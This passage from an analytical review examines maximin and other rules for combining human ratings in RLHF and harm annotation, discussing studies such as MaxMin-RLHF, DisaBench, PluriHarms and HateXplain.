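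Another possibility is to maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) tests such a floor on preferences estimated from the choices of 2,387 annotators. Ordinary RLHF, maximising average welfare without a floor, and a rule that nobody can manipulate all left some people harmed. The floor kept everyone's estimated welfare above the chosen level, but it lowered the average, and by more as the floor rose. These results are calculated from a simple model of what people want and depend on the estimates being right. A floor also gives raters a reason to claim that a reply would put them below it.

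Finally, a developer could charge people for their influence. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* cites earlier work that uses money to reward truthful reports, though Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments often impractical. The level reading faces a more basic obstacle, because no system of payments can guarantee honest ratings under it. Suppose the other raters' lowest scores are 2 for one reply and 4 for another, and payments are measured in the same units as scores. If a rater's true scores are 5 and 1, honesty gets them the first reply, since the minimums are 2 and 1, and they will stay honest only if that reply costs them at most 4 points more than the second. If a rater's true scores are 9 and 4, honesty gets them the second reply, since the minimums are 2 and 4, and they will stay honest only if the first reply costs at least 5 points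 more. No price difference meets both conditions.

Under the complaint reading, payments can deter exaggeration when there are only two replies. The developer could charge any rater whose complaint changes the result an amount equal to the largest complaint on the other side. In the running example, the fifth rater would have to pay 2 points to get B, a gain of only 1. In practice, the payments would have to be in money. Richer raters could then afford to block more replies, which is an odd result for a rule motivated by concern for the least advantaged.

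## Experiments that trained models with it

Error and exaggeration matter only if the choice of aggregation rule changes what a model produces. Several teams have tested whether it does, mostly with rules that protect the worst-served group rather than the strongest individual objector. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) reports the earliest of these tests, which is also the closest to maximin weighting because it takes the minimum over individual people.

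### Choosing consensus statements by the lowest score

The team, based at DeepMind, wanted a language model to help people with different opinions find a statement they could all accept. They recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom and put them in 746 small groups. For each question, such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads, the procedure had five steps:

1. Each participant writes a short opinion.
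2. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, reads the opinions and drafts 16 possible consensus statements.
3. A reward model reads one participant's opinion together with one draft and predicts how far that person would agree. It does this for every participant and every draft.
4. A welfare function combines the predictions into a group score for each draft, and the draft with the highest score wins.
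5. The participants rate the winning draft from 1 to 7 for agreement and for quality.

The welfare function in the fourth step can be the mean, the minimum or anything in between. If it is the minimum, the procedure picks the draft whose least satisfied reader has the highest predicted score. This follows the level reading of the strongest objection, which treats the least satisfied reader as the strongest objector.

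The rule only chose among 16 finished drafts and did not set a training loss, so it could not help a person whose objection every draft neglected. The team fine-tuned Chinchilla on statements that participants had rated highly for quality, and left agreement out of this step so that the drafts would express a range of positions. They also varied the welfare function at random during training, but only to decide which drafts participants would rate.

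The main version ranked drafts by predicted mean agreement. Participants preferred its statements to those of Chinchilla with only a prompt more than 70 percent of the time. On questions that divided a group, everyone at least somewhat agreed with its statement 40.8 percent of the time, compared with 31.9 percent for the same fine-tuned model without ranking. The statements also depended on what people had written. When the team secretly left someone's opinion out of the prompt, that person's agreement was about half a point lower, but their rating of the statement's quality hardly changed.

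The main version also did better than every baseline on the lowest agreement rating in the group, although it ranked drafts only by the mean. Ranking by the minimum might have done better still. The team ran a further experiment with three versions, which ranked drafts by the mean, the Nash product and the minimum. They then scored the winning statements on all three measures, using the participants' real ratings. None of the versions scored best on the measure it had used for ranking, though each would be expected to.

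Choosing statements by their minimum rating did not raise that rating. Only one of the nine comparisons differed reliably from an even split, and in that one the statements chosen by the mean had the higher minimum rating. This is weak evidence that maximin backfires, because nine independent comparisons at the usual 95 percent confidence level have a 37 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. It is safer to conclude that the choice of rule made no detectable difference to the average rating or to the strongest dissenter's.

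### Why the minimum might have made no difference

Bakker and colleagues suggest that the three rules have similar results because ranking by the mean already helps the strongest dissenters. This fits their main findings. If a mild compromise pleases nearly everyone, the draft with the highest mean will usually also have the highest minimum.

The participants may also have disagreed too little for the experiment to show a difference between the rules. All of them lived in one country, and the team removed questions that seemed likely to attract extremist views or discriminatory language. On about half of the questions in the main evaluation, everyone in the group started on the same side.

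Another possibility is that the 16 drafts were too alike, since one model wrote them all from the same opinions. Even with perfect predictions, picking the best of 16 raises a score by an average of only about 1.8 times the standard deviation among the drafts. If the drafts' lowest ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, for example, choosing by the minimum could add about half a point. However, ranking by the mean did improve on unranked drafts, so the drafts must have differed in some way people cared about. Perhaps some were better written, in which case everyone would tend to rate the same drafts higher and every rule would choose much the same draft.

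Errors in the reward model would distort the minimum more than the mean. Suppose each of five predictions has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The mean is typically off by about 0.45 because the errors partly cancel. The minimum is typically off by a full point if one person is far below the rest. If the five people agree equally, it is off by about 1.3, because the lowest of five predictions is usually one that is too low. Maximin depends on the prediction for a single person, and errors may also cause it to pick the wrong person as the strongest objector.

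Another problem is that the team trained the reward model on which of two statements a given participant preferred, and such comparisons do not show how much the participant agreed with either. Suppose person P's true agreement is 3 with statement S and 5 with statement T, while person Q's is 6 with S and 5 with T. T has both the higher mean and the higher minimum. Now suppose the reward model scores both statements 3 points too low for Q, giving 3 and 2. It still predicts Q's preference correctly, and T still has the higher mean. But the minimum is now 3 for S and 2 for T, so the minimum rule picks the wrong statement. The training loss does not penalise this kind of error, though a large model may avoid the worst of it by treating similar opinions alike. Bakker and colleagues say they assume comparability between participants for simplicity.

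These explanations have different consequences for maximin weighting. If the drafts were too alike or the participants too agreeable, the rule might still matter in a sharper dispute, such as one about harm. If the reward model could not identify the strongest objector, the rule would fail in the cases for which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose it. Asking participants to rate all 16 drafts would help to distinguish these explanations, because it would show whether a draft with a higher minimum rating existed. The study that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite as a precedent shows that a developer can apply the rule to individuals, but not that doing so helps the person who objects most.

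### Training for the worst-served group

*MaxMin-RLHF* builds the minimum into training itself, but takes it over groups of raters. It starts from a proof that a single reward model serves minorities badly. Suppose 80 percent of raters prefer the first of two replies with probability 0.9, and the other 20 percent prefer it with probability 0.1. A single reward model fits the pooled data, in which the first reply wins 74 percent of the time. Its estimate of 0.74 is 0.16 away from the majority's probability and 0.64 away from the minority's.

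With two groups, this distance for a given group is ε(1 − η), where ε is the difference between the groups' probabilities and η is the given group's share of the data. *MaxMin-RLHF* proves that the error in the reward model's parameters for that group is at least ε(1 − η)/4D, where D is an upper limit on the size of the features that describe a reply. A second theorem uses this result to give a lower bound on how much worse the fine-tuned model does for the group than a model trained for that group alone. The bound is larger for groups that are small or have unusual preferences.

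*MaxMin-RLHF* presents this as an impossibility result, but the result does not show that maximizing the minimum is the right remedy. When two groups want opposite things, any single model, including one trained by maximin, will do worse for at least one group than a model trained only for that group. The theorem is a good reason to learn each group's preferences separately, but it does not establish how to combine them. For that, the paper appeals to the egalitarian rule.

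Developers often do not know which group a rater belongs to, so the method infers it from the rater's choices by expectation-maximisation. The developer chooses how many reward models to use. The method assigns each rater to the reward model that makes their recorded choices most probable, then retrains each reward model on its members' choices. It repeats these two steps until the groups settle. In the experiments, which used two groups of simulated raters, every rater was in the right group after the fourth round.

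At each step of training the language model, the method compares the groups' average rewards under the current model and updates the model to raise the lowest one. It assigns a lone objector whose views match neither group to the closer one, where the objector has little influence.

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue film reviews. In the training data, 80 percent of the preferences were for positive sentiment and 20 percent for brevity. With a single reward model, the text became positive but stayed long. With maximin, it became both positive and short. A review can easily be both, so the experiment shows that ordinary training can neglect a minority even when both groups could be satisfied. It doesn't show what happens when the groups' preferences conflict.

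The second experiment used Tulu2-7B and three pairs of groups with different preferences. GPT-4 simulated the raters. For one of the pairs, *MaxMin-RLHF* reports how accurately a single reward model predicted each group's choices. When the groups were equal in size, accuracy was 66.8 percent for the first group and 70.4 percent for the second. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy was 71.6 percent for that group and 42.0 percent for the minority, which is worse than chance.

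GPT-4 also judged the finished models by comparing their answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won. Group B is the minority in the last row.

| Training method | Pair 1: A | Pair 1: B | Pair 2: A | Pair 2: B | Pair 3: A | Pair 3: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin over groups | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
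| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

Compared with the last row, maximin raises the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points without lowering the majority's. But according to the setup, the raters used for clustering were evenly split, so the second row looks like the fairer comparison. Giving the two groups equal numbers accounts for about half of the minority's gain in the first pair and more than two thirds in the others. This replaces averaging over raters with averaging over groups and doesn't require a minimum. Maximin's remaining advantage for group B is 8 points in the first pair and 2 to 3 points in the other two, where one prompt changes the win rate by 2 points.

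It is also suspicious that maximin did better than equal averaging for both groups in all three pairs. If the groups' interests conflicted, protecting one should have made results worse for the other. Training two separate reward models may have helped more than taking the minimum did, because a single model trained on contradictory choices learns neither set well. An experiment could test this by keeping the two reward models and training on the mean of their scores.

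### Worst-case training without a reward model

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply a similar idea to DPO, which trains the language model directly on comparisons. Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts people's choices. Their version minimises the loss of the group with the highest one:

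min over models of [max over groups g of L(model, data from g)].

The algorithm gives every group a weight. Whenever it draws a comparison from a group, it multiplies that group's weight by a number that grows with the loss, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Groups whose losses stay high therefore gain more and more influence on the model. This update is more gradual than the one in *MaxMin-RLHF*, which uses only the worst-served group at each step.

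Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on survey data about opinions in different countries, again taking the minimum over groups. They report that it considerably improved results for the worst-performing groups, narrowed the gaps between groups, and predicted preferences more accurately than methods that ignore the worst case. They also warn that the objective may be too conservative and reduce average performance, and propose a version that balances the worst case against the average.

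One limitation of the method as a test of maximin weighting is that the prompt includes a label for the group, so the model can learn to give different answers to different groups. That avoids many of the conflicts that maximin weighting is supposed to settle. Tailoring replies to each group would suit a rater who wants a chatbot that avoids frank answers about sex, but it cannot help when a reply to one person endangers someone else.

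The other is that a high loss need not mean that a group is badly off. Suppose the members of one group always agree with each other, while those of another split evenly on every comparison. A model can predict the first group almost perfectly and bring its loss close to 0. For the second group, the loss can never fall below ln 2, about 0.69, because nobody can predict an even split. The algorithm would keep moving weight to the divided group even after the model could improve no further on it. Ramesh and colleagues also point out that the groups can be topics instead of people. A method of this kind might equally keep a model's chemistry answers from getting worse as its physics answers improve.

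### Minimum, mean and adaptive weights

More recently, *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared several rules in otherwise identical training. The training was federated, meaning that each group kept its data private and sent only scores to a central server. The groups were countries in the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes. A small version of Google's Gemma model predicted how people would answer each multiple-choice survey question, either by giving each option a probability or by ranking the options. It earned a reward from each country according to how closely its answer matched that country's opinions.

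The server combined these rewards separately for each question, by taking the minimum, the maximum, the mean or a weighted combination. In this respect the experiment is closer to maximin weighting than *MaxMin-RLHF* is, because a country's good result on one question cannot make up for a bad one on another.

The surveys recorded real people's answers, but some countries had no answers to some questions, so another model predicted each country's opinions. The experiment used the same predictions to compute both the training rewards and the test scores. A rule could therefore score well by fitting the predicted opinions, even if those differed from people's actual opinions.

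When the model learned to rank the options, using a reward that gives more credit for placing the top options correctly, the minimum rule did worse than taking the mean, even for the lowest-scoring country. On a scale from 0 to 1, it had an average score of 0.53 and a worst-country score of 0.44, compared with 0.58 and 0.47 for the mean. Srewa and colleagues report a worst-country score of 0.61 for their own weighted method in this condition, but their results table lists 0.61 as the method's average and 0.45 as its minimum.

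The same team ran a larger comparison in *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), training three models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. They used the global surveys and a set of American ones, with groups defined by features such as religion, income and political party. As before, the minimum is over groups, and a model predicts each group's opinions.

Their own method, adaptive aggregation, tracks how well the model has served each group over time and gives more weight to groups it has served badly. A group whose past score is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight, and one whose score is 0.3 lower gets about 20 times, but every group keeps some influence. Once the groups' scores are nearly equal, the method returns to the plain mean. It is therefore a kind of prioritarian rule that applies only when groups differ enough, much as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reserve maximin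 weighting for significant disagreement.

The table shows the results for the ranking task. Each cell gives the worst-served group's score, followed by the average over all groups.

| Survey and model | Minimum | Mean | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma | 0.420 / 0.475 | 0.359 / 0.469 | 0.461 / 0.511 |
| Countries, Llama | 0.431 / 0.451 | 0.417 / 0.526 | 0.487 / 0.536 |
| Countries, Qwen | 0.409 / 0.422 | 0.353 / 0.416 | 0.429 / 0.442 |
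| US groups, Gemma | 0.312 / 0.500 | 0.309 / 0.518 | 0.315 / 0.503 |
| US groups, Llama | 0.294 / 0.434 | 0.270 / 0.475 | 0.285 / 0.499 |
| US groups, Qwen | 0.237 / 0.428 | 0.210 / 0.424 | 0.230 / 0.450 |

The worst-served group does better under the minimum rule than under the mean in all six runs, by 0.03 on average, while the average over all groups falls by 0.02. That drop ranges from zero in three runs to 0.075 for Llama on the global surveys. But the adaptive method has a higher worst-group score than the minimum rule in four of the six runs, and a higher average in all six. In three runs, the minimum rule left the worst-served group slightly below where it had been before reinforcement learning began.

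The minimum rule's advantage over the mean largely disappears when the models predict probabilities instead of rankings. In three of those six runs, the mean produced the higher worst-group score, by between 0.001 and 0.013. In another, with Qwen on the global surveys, the minimum rule was far ahead, at 0.786 against 0.706. But training on the mean also left the average score, which it was meant to raise, slightly lower than before reinforcement learning, so this looks more like a failed training run than a drawback of treating groups equally. The tables give no margins of error, so it is hard to know how many of the smaller differences would appear again in a second run.

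Aiming at the minimum reward is not the best way to raise it. Srewa and colleagues point out that the minimum rule discards the rewards of every group but one, and say that learning can stall once the worst group improves. A model may learn faster from all the groups at once, especially when they mostly want similar things.

The test also differs from the rule, which maximises the lowest group score on each question, because it averages each group's scores across questions before taking the lowest. Suppose there are two groups and two questions. On the first question, one model scores 0.9 with the first group and 0.5 with the second, and on the other question the scores are reversed. A second model scores 0.6 with both groups on both questions. The rule favours the second model, by 0.6 to 0.5, but the test favours the first, by 0.7 to 0.6. As with maximin applied separately in each institution,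 protecting the minimum on every question can leave everyone with less overall. But where one bad reply could get someone killed, the lowest score on that question is what matters, and a test based on averages would miss the benefit of raising it.

Srewa and colleagues also report a fairness index, which is 1 when every group has the same score. The index measures equality rather than how well the worst-served group does, so it can be high even if every group's score is low. It resembles the equity condition that Botan and colleagues distinguish from maximin. On the global surveys, the original Gemma model had an index of 0.94 when predicting probabilities, even though its scores were much lower than after training.

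### Who rates, and on what scale

Of these experiments, only the one by Bakker and colleagues collected new ratings from people, who rated statements about politics. The study by Ali and colleagues is closer to the topic of harm, because its participants rated the toxicity of a model's replies. It compared five ways of handling disagreement, none of which used a minimum, and also tested how the choice of raters and the rating scale affect the finished model.

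A model without safety training wrote the replies to prompts about gender. Each of the 1,095 participants rated five replies, so each reply had about three raters. Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on ratings from one part of the sample at a time. GPT-4o-mini scored the results, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85 percent of the time.

Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. On the same measure, keeping every rating cut toxicity by 0.242. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

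In all three comparisons, training on the stricter group's ratings produced the better score. Men rated the replies as 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did. This is indirect evidence that training on the harshest ratings would push a model further in the direction the ratings measure. It is weaker support for the Rawlsian case for the rule, because White participants were the stricter group in the comparison by race, and deferring to the strictest rater would often have meant overruling Black participants.

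The differences between groups are smaller than those caused by some technical choices. Replacing a majority vote with the full set of ratings improved the toxicity result by 0.084, more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. Training on five-point ratings cut toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 when the team merged the ratings into three categories and 0.198 with two. Only the difference between five points and two was clearly reliable. A fine scale matters even more for a rule that depends on the strength of an objection, because with two categories every objection looks equally strong.

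The training algorithm had a larger effect than either the raters or the scale. When Ali and colleagues trained models for both emotional awareness and low toxicity, DPO cut toxicity by 0.159, while Group Relative Policy Optimization cut it by only 0.020. (The "group" is a set of replies to one prompt, not a group of people.) Researchers who changed the aggregation rule and the algorithm in the same experiment could easily mistake one effect for the other.

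Ali and colleagues' data would allow a fairly direct test of maximin weighting. A sixth training set could keep only the harshest toxicity rating for each reply, with the models and the algorithm unchanged. With harsher labels, the model might learn to avoid more kinds of harm, or so many replies might be marked as toxic that it could no longer learn which were worst. Researchers would need to measure helpfulness as well as toxicity, because a model that refused every request would have an almost perfect toxicity score. They would also need to ask the people who gave the harshest ratings whether they found the new replies any better.

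## Studies of how people rate harm

A rater may give a harsh rating for at least three reasons: they noticed a harm that others missed, they made a mistake, or they apply a stricter standard to everything. The case for maximin weighting is strongest if harsh ratings often reflect harms that others missed, and weakest if they are often mistakes. Datasets that keep each person's ratings, instead of one combined label, offer some evidence about how common each reason is.

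### Who gives the harshest ratings

In 2023, Aroyo and colleagues published an early dataset of this kind, DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety). According to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, it records raters' demographic backgrounds and their graduated ratings of how safe chatbot conversations are, so researchers can study how the method of combining ratings changes the result. *PluriHarms* points out that Aroyo and colleagues did not systematically look for the cases that people were most likely to disagree about.

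*PluriHarms* examines requests that people disagree about when judging harm. The study started from 5,692 requests that a user might make of a chatbot, and a language model wrote 11 versions of each, from harmless to plainly dangerous. An algorithm then picked 150, almost two thirds of them from the middle of the range. One hundred people in the United States each rated all 150 for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. They disagreed about a request for the objects that the academic literature most often records in cases of self-harm, which could come from a researcher or from someone looking for a method.

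The content of a request was the best predictor of its rating and explained 27 percent of the variation. Ratings were higher for requests involving harm to children, self-harm or crime. Other things being equal, they were lower for requests involving psychological or social harm. These harms are closer to the ones that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a majority might miss. The lower ratings fit their worry but aren't necessarily wrong, since many psychological harms are less serious than physical ones.

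Raters' own traits explained only 2 percent of the variation in ratings, or 7 percent when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits. People gave higher ratings if they used social media often or had seen more toxicity online, and lower ratings if they were male, liberal or more educated. Experience of toxicity could make someone better informed, while political differences look more like differences in values. Some traits mattered more for particular requests, but these effects were small. Political affiliation, for instance, affected how much weight people gave to harm to children.

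Because these effects are so weak, a developer could not reliably predict from demographic data who would object most to a given request. This is one reason to prefer a rule based on the objection itself, whoever makes it.

But some of the disagreement was systematic. When *PluriHarms* showed the language model GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 requests, the model predicted that person's ratings of the other 50 with an average error of about 20 points. With the panel's mean ratings instead, the error was about 25 points. Each person therefore has a fairly stable way of rating. That could mean having distinctive views about which requests are dangerous or adding 20 points to everything, and the improvement doesn't show which is more common.

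### When one objection is enough

*DisaBench* gives more direct evidence of what would happen if developers followed the strongest objector. It tested three language models on 175 prompts about disability. Some of the failures were physically dangerous, such as telling a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. Others were subtler, such as giving a user with agoraphobia a full list of what could go wrong outdoors.

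Four annotators, whose lived experience ranged from low vision to mental illness, divided up 525 responses so that two of them judged each one. The two agreed on 382 responses and called 17.5 percent of those (about 67) harmful. A fifth rater decided the other 143, judging 57 harmful and 86 safe. The only labels were "harmful" and "safe", so they do not show how strongly anyone objected. The nearest equivalent of maximin weighting is to count a response as harmful if either of its two annotators did.

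| Rule | Responses counted as harmful | Share of 525 |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators must object | 67 | 12.8% |
| The fifth rater decides disputes | 124 | 23.6% |
| One objection is enough | 210 | 40.0% |

The choice of rule can therefore triple the measured harm rate without changing any ratings. If the fifth rater was right every time, letting one objection decide catches 57 more harmful responses than requiring two, but wrongly labels 86 safe ones harmful. That is worth it if missing a harmful response is more than about one and a half times as bad as mislabeling a safe one, as it plainly is for dangerous advice.

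This calculation, however, treats the fifth rater's verdicts as correct, so following the objector can only look worse than adjudication. Some of those verdicts may well have been wrong, because the fifth rater had expertise in red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model fail) but no lived experience of disability. *DisaBench* reports that this person flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the harm. If 15 of the 86 "safe" verdicts were wrong and all the other verdicts were right, the objectors would have been right in most of the disputes.

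When the two annotators disagreed, the fifth rater also in effect cast a third vote, giving one side a two-to-one majority. Comparing maximin weighting with the adjudicated rate is therefore partly a comparison with majority voting, and it cannot show which method is better for finding harm.

Agreement was lowest on whether responses were pitying (Cohen's kappa 0.09) and on whether they ignored a disability where it mattered (0.18). The team thinks disabled people themselves disagree about these harms, so some disputes may have no single right answer. The team recommends using more than one adjudicator with relevant experience in future, which could at least show how much the result depends on who decides. Existing software could not replace them, since the two automatic classifiers that the team tried flagged only 1 and 2 percent of the responses that annotators had labelled harmful.

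### Stricter standards

The four *DisaBench* annotators also rated how harmful the prompts themselves were, from 1 to 5. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm in almost exactly the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. On a panel of all four, the strictest would probably give the harshest rating repeatedly by using higher numbers, without noticing anything the others missed.

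Knowledge also seems to have played some part, since each annotator gave their highest ratings to categories that matched their own experience of disability. Affected people may recognise harms that others overlook, although they may also just feel those harms more strongly.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* finds a similar difference in standards in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. In the test set, 950 posts had split labels. For 405 of them, nobody chose "normal", so all three workers objected to the post and disagreed only about whether it was bad enough to count as hate speech.

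HateXplain also asked annotators to highlight the words that justified their label. If the disputes came from careless reading, people who chose different labels should have highlighted different words. In 58 percent of such pairs, more than half of the words highlighted by either person were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed. On average, the overlap was no lower than between people who chose the same label. This suggests that most of them saw the same evidence but applied different standards to it, though it can't show whose standard was better.

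In this dataset, 35.5 percent of the posts that the majority labelled normal had a dissenter, who must have chosen "offensive" or "hate speech". Maximin weighting would give all of these posts their harshest label, and a moderation system trained on the result would learn to treat them as harmful.

One possible remedy is to calibrate the ratings by adjusting for how each person uses the scale. Suppose one rater gives a request 80 for harm but usually gives about 75, while another gives it 60 but usually gives about 20. If the developer subtracts each person's average, the first rating becomes about 5 and the second about 40, so the second rater now has the strongest objection and determines the result.

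If the first rater is strict because long experience of online abuse has taught them what to look for, subtracting their average throws away some of what they know. The correction is also too simple for many panels. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI* that people often differ in how they use a scale in more complicated ways than a constant shift.

Researchers tested what each harm score means in practice. Ordinary raters scored AI-generated images from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), and five experts following strict guidelines labelled each image safe or unsafe. For each group of raters, the researchers calculated how often the experts chose "unsafe" for images with each score. If a group's higher scores signal greater danger, that figure should rise at every step. Among East Asian raters, it did not rise consistently between 1 and 3.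 Groups of East Asian and Latino raters still separated unsafe images from safe ones about as well as other groups, but the finer differences between their scores were less informative about the experts' labels.

The level reading of maximin weighting depends on those finer differences, because it assumes that one person's 3 is worse than another's 2. The test can show where that assumption is doubtful, but it uses the experts' guidelines as the reference, so a group that reacts to harms the guidelines omit will seem to use the scale badly. Mishra and colleagues also found that scores tracked the experts' verdicts less well for biased images than for sexual or violent ones. A developer would therefore have the least reliable calibration for bias, where the proposal matters most because it is one of the areas where Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect majorities to miss things.

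### Are strong objections just noise?

If strict raters were mostly careless, giving one of them all the weight would be a mistake, whatever its moral appeal. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested raters' consistency by comparing the scores each person in *PluriHarms* gave to requests with similar meanings. When the researchers judged two requests equivalent, a person's scores for them differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing.

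Inconsistent raters were more permissive. The more consistent half of the panel rated harm 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between a person's inconsistency and their mean harm rating was −0.65. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests.

This is good evidence against dismissing strict raters as noise. It also suggests an advantage of maximin weighting over averaging. In the reactor case, the 0 is the obvious mistake. It affects an average, but a developer who follows the harshest rating will ignore it as long as another rater sees the danger. Maximin is vulnerable only to errors in the strict direction, which may be less common.

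Despite this result, the harshest rating of a particular request may come from an unreliable person. Suppose a consistent rater gives every request in a set 70, while an erratic one gives half of them 27 and the other half 87. The erratic rater is 13 points more lenient on average but still gives the higher rating half the time. The highest rating on a panel tends to come from people whose ratings vary widely, even if they are usually lenient.

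The limits of the scale may also explain some of the correlation. A rater who scores most dangerous requests between 90 and 100 has much less room to be inconsistent about them than one who scores them around 50.

Some low scores may not express an objection. In PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone gave identical content very different scores, and judged that in 25 of them the person had no real preference. Maximin weighting would treat the 10 as a strong objection, even though the greeting contains nothing to object to.

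A developer could deal with this by repeating a few items and giving less weight to raters who contradict themselves. Screening raters by background would not work, because demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters improves the reward model.

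### Harm to oneself and harm to others

Who objects most can depend on whether people are rating harm to themselves or to others. In *Just a Strange Pic* (2025), Wang, Díaz and colleagues asked 637 people to rate about 50 AI-generated images each, from a set of 1,000. For each image, people rated how harmful they found it and how harmful others would find it, both on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Annotators | Harm to self | Harm to others |
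|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Latino | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |

Every group expected others to find the images more harmful than they did themselves, but the size of the gap varied by group. Black annotators' average was 0.39 points above White annotators' when they rated harm to themselves, but only 0.19 points above when they rated harm to others. A developer who asks only about harm to others will therefore measure a smaller difference between these two groups. Black annotators had the highest average for harm to themselves and South Asian annotators had the highest for harm to others, though by a margin too small to mean much.

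The two questions also suit different arguments for maximin weighting. Scanlon's contractualism is based on what each person could object to on their own behalf, so it is closer to the question about harm to oneself. A rating of harm to others is partly a prediction, and the person who predicts the worst reaction has no complaint of their own. The argument that objectors notice overlooked dangers fits the question about harm to others better, because someone who recognises a coded insult against another group can report it there without claiming to be hurt by it.

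Wang and colleagues write that annotators were more consistent about harm to themselves, but they report a higher agreement score for harm to others (0.658) than for harm to self (0.568), so it is unclear which question produces more agreement.

The team also tested whether people react mainly to pictures of their own group. Women's two ratings were 0.155 points closer together than men's, and the difference was still 0.140 after the team removed the 350 sexual or gender-related images. The gap between White and other annotators also hardly changed when the team removed the images about race and nationality. Greater sensitivity to harm in these groups was therefore not limited to harms aimed at them. Experience could still teach people to notice harm, but it would have to make them more sensitive to harm in general.

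Annotators left 5,372 comments, which help explain what a high harm rating can mean. Some people found an image disturbing because the model had drawn a face badly. Some judged the prompt instead of the image, including one who said the image was harmless but the prompt definitely was not. A rule that follows the highest rating would count these reactions along with warnings about real harm.

Disgust may also raise harm ratings. Ratings tended to be higher when comments expressed concern about purity, a moral theme connected with disgust, or about care or equality. But GPT-4o classified the comments, and when the team checked it against human coders on a separate set of posts, it found only a fifth of the posts about purity. The comments show that disgust affects some ratings, but they are not a reliable measure of how often.

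### Other ways to use split ratings

Several methods try to protect minority judgments without letting the harshest rater decide. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, is an early example. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* describes it as a system that learns to predict each annotator's judgment and lets the developer choose how much weight each demographic group gets. For posts about a religious minority, a developer could give members of that minority half the weight.

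Jury learning requires the developer to choose and defend the weights openly, whereas under maximin weighting the scores determine who decides. Jury learning therefore makes it harder for one person to gain control by exaggerating, but it needs demographic data, which HateXplain lacks.

How the predictions are combined matters as much as the predictions themselves. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* reports on a model that had a separate output for each annotator and averaged those outputs. It was 54.5 percent accurate on disputed posts, compared with 57.9 percent for a model trained on majority labels. Averaging may have obscured the minority views that the separate outputs had learned.

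Fleisig and colleagues (2023) focus on the people a statement is about. They argue that the majority may be systematically wrong when the targeted group is a minority of the annotators, and show that modelling that group's ratings recovers information that a combined label loses. Compared with maximin weighting, this approach better fits the moral and epistemic reasons for listening to affected people. But it doesn't settle what to do when members of the group disagree, as the *DisaBench* annotators often did.

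In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) come closer to maximin weighting, but their objectors are language models. Three models judged eleven models' responses to 901 socially sensitive prompts. For each kind of harm, the researchers combined the judges' scores with a smooth maximum, the counterpart of the smooth minimum S_β, and set β to 5. A larger β brings the result closer to the highest score.

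Scores run from 0 for no harm to 1 for the greatest harm. If two judges give 0 and a lone objector gives 1, the result is 0.78, about two thirds of the way from the mean of 0.33 to the maximum of 1. If the judges give 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, the result is 0.29, less than a fifth of the way from the mean of 0.27 to the maximum of 0.4.

The objector thus has more influence when the disagreement is larger. This is much like the "significant disagreement" condition in the proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, but it needs no threshold. A developer could apply the same formula to human ratings.

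SHARP offers little evidence about whether that would work well. The ranking of the eleven models stays the same if β is about 6.7 or 4 instead of 5, but those values change the first result only to 0.84 or 0.73. That range is too narrow to show how much the lone objector's extra influence matters. Abhishek and colleagues did not check the judges against human ratings, and the judges partly overlap with the models under test. A model can also get a low harm score by refusing to answer, because the method does not measure usefulness.

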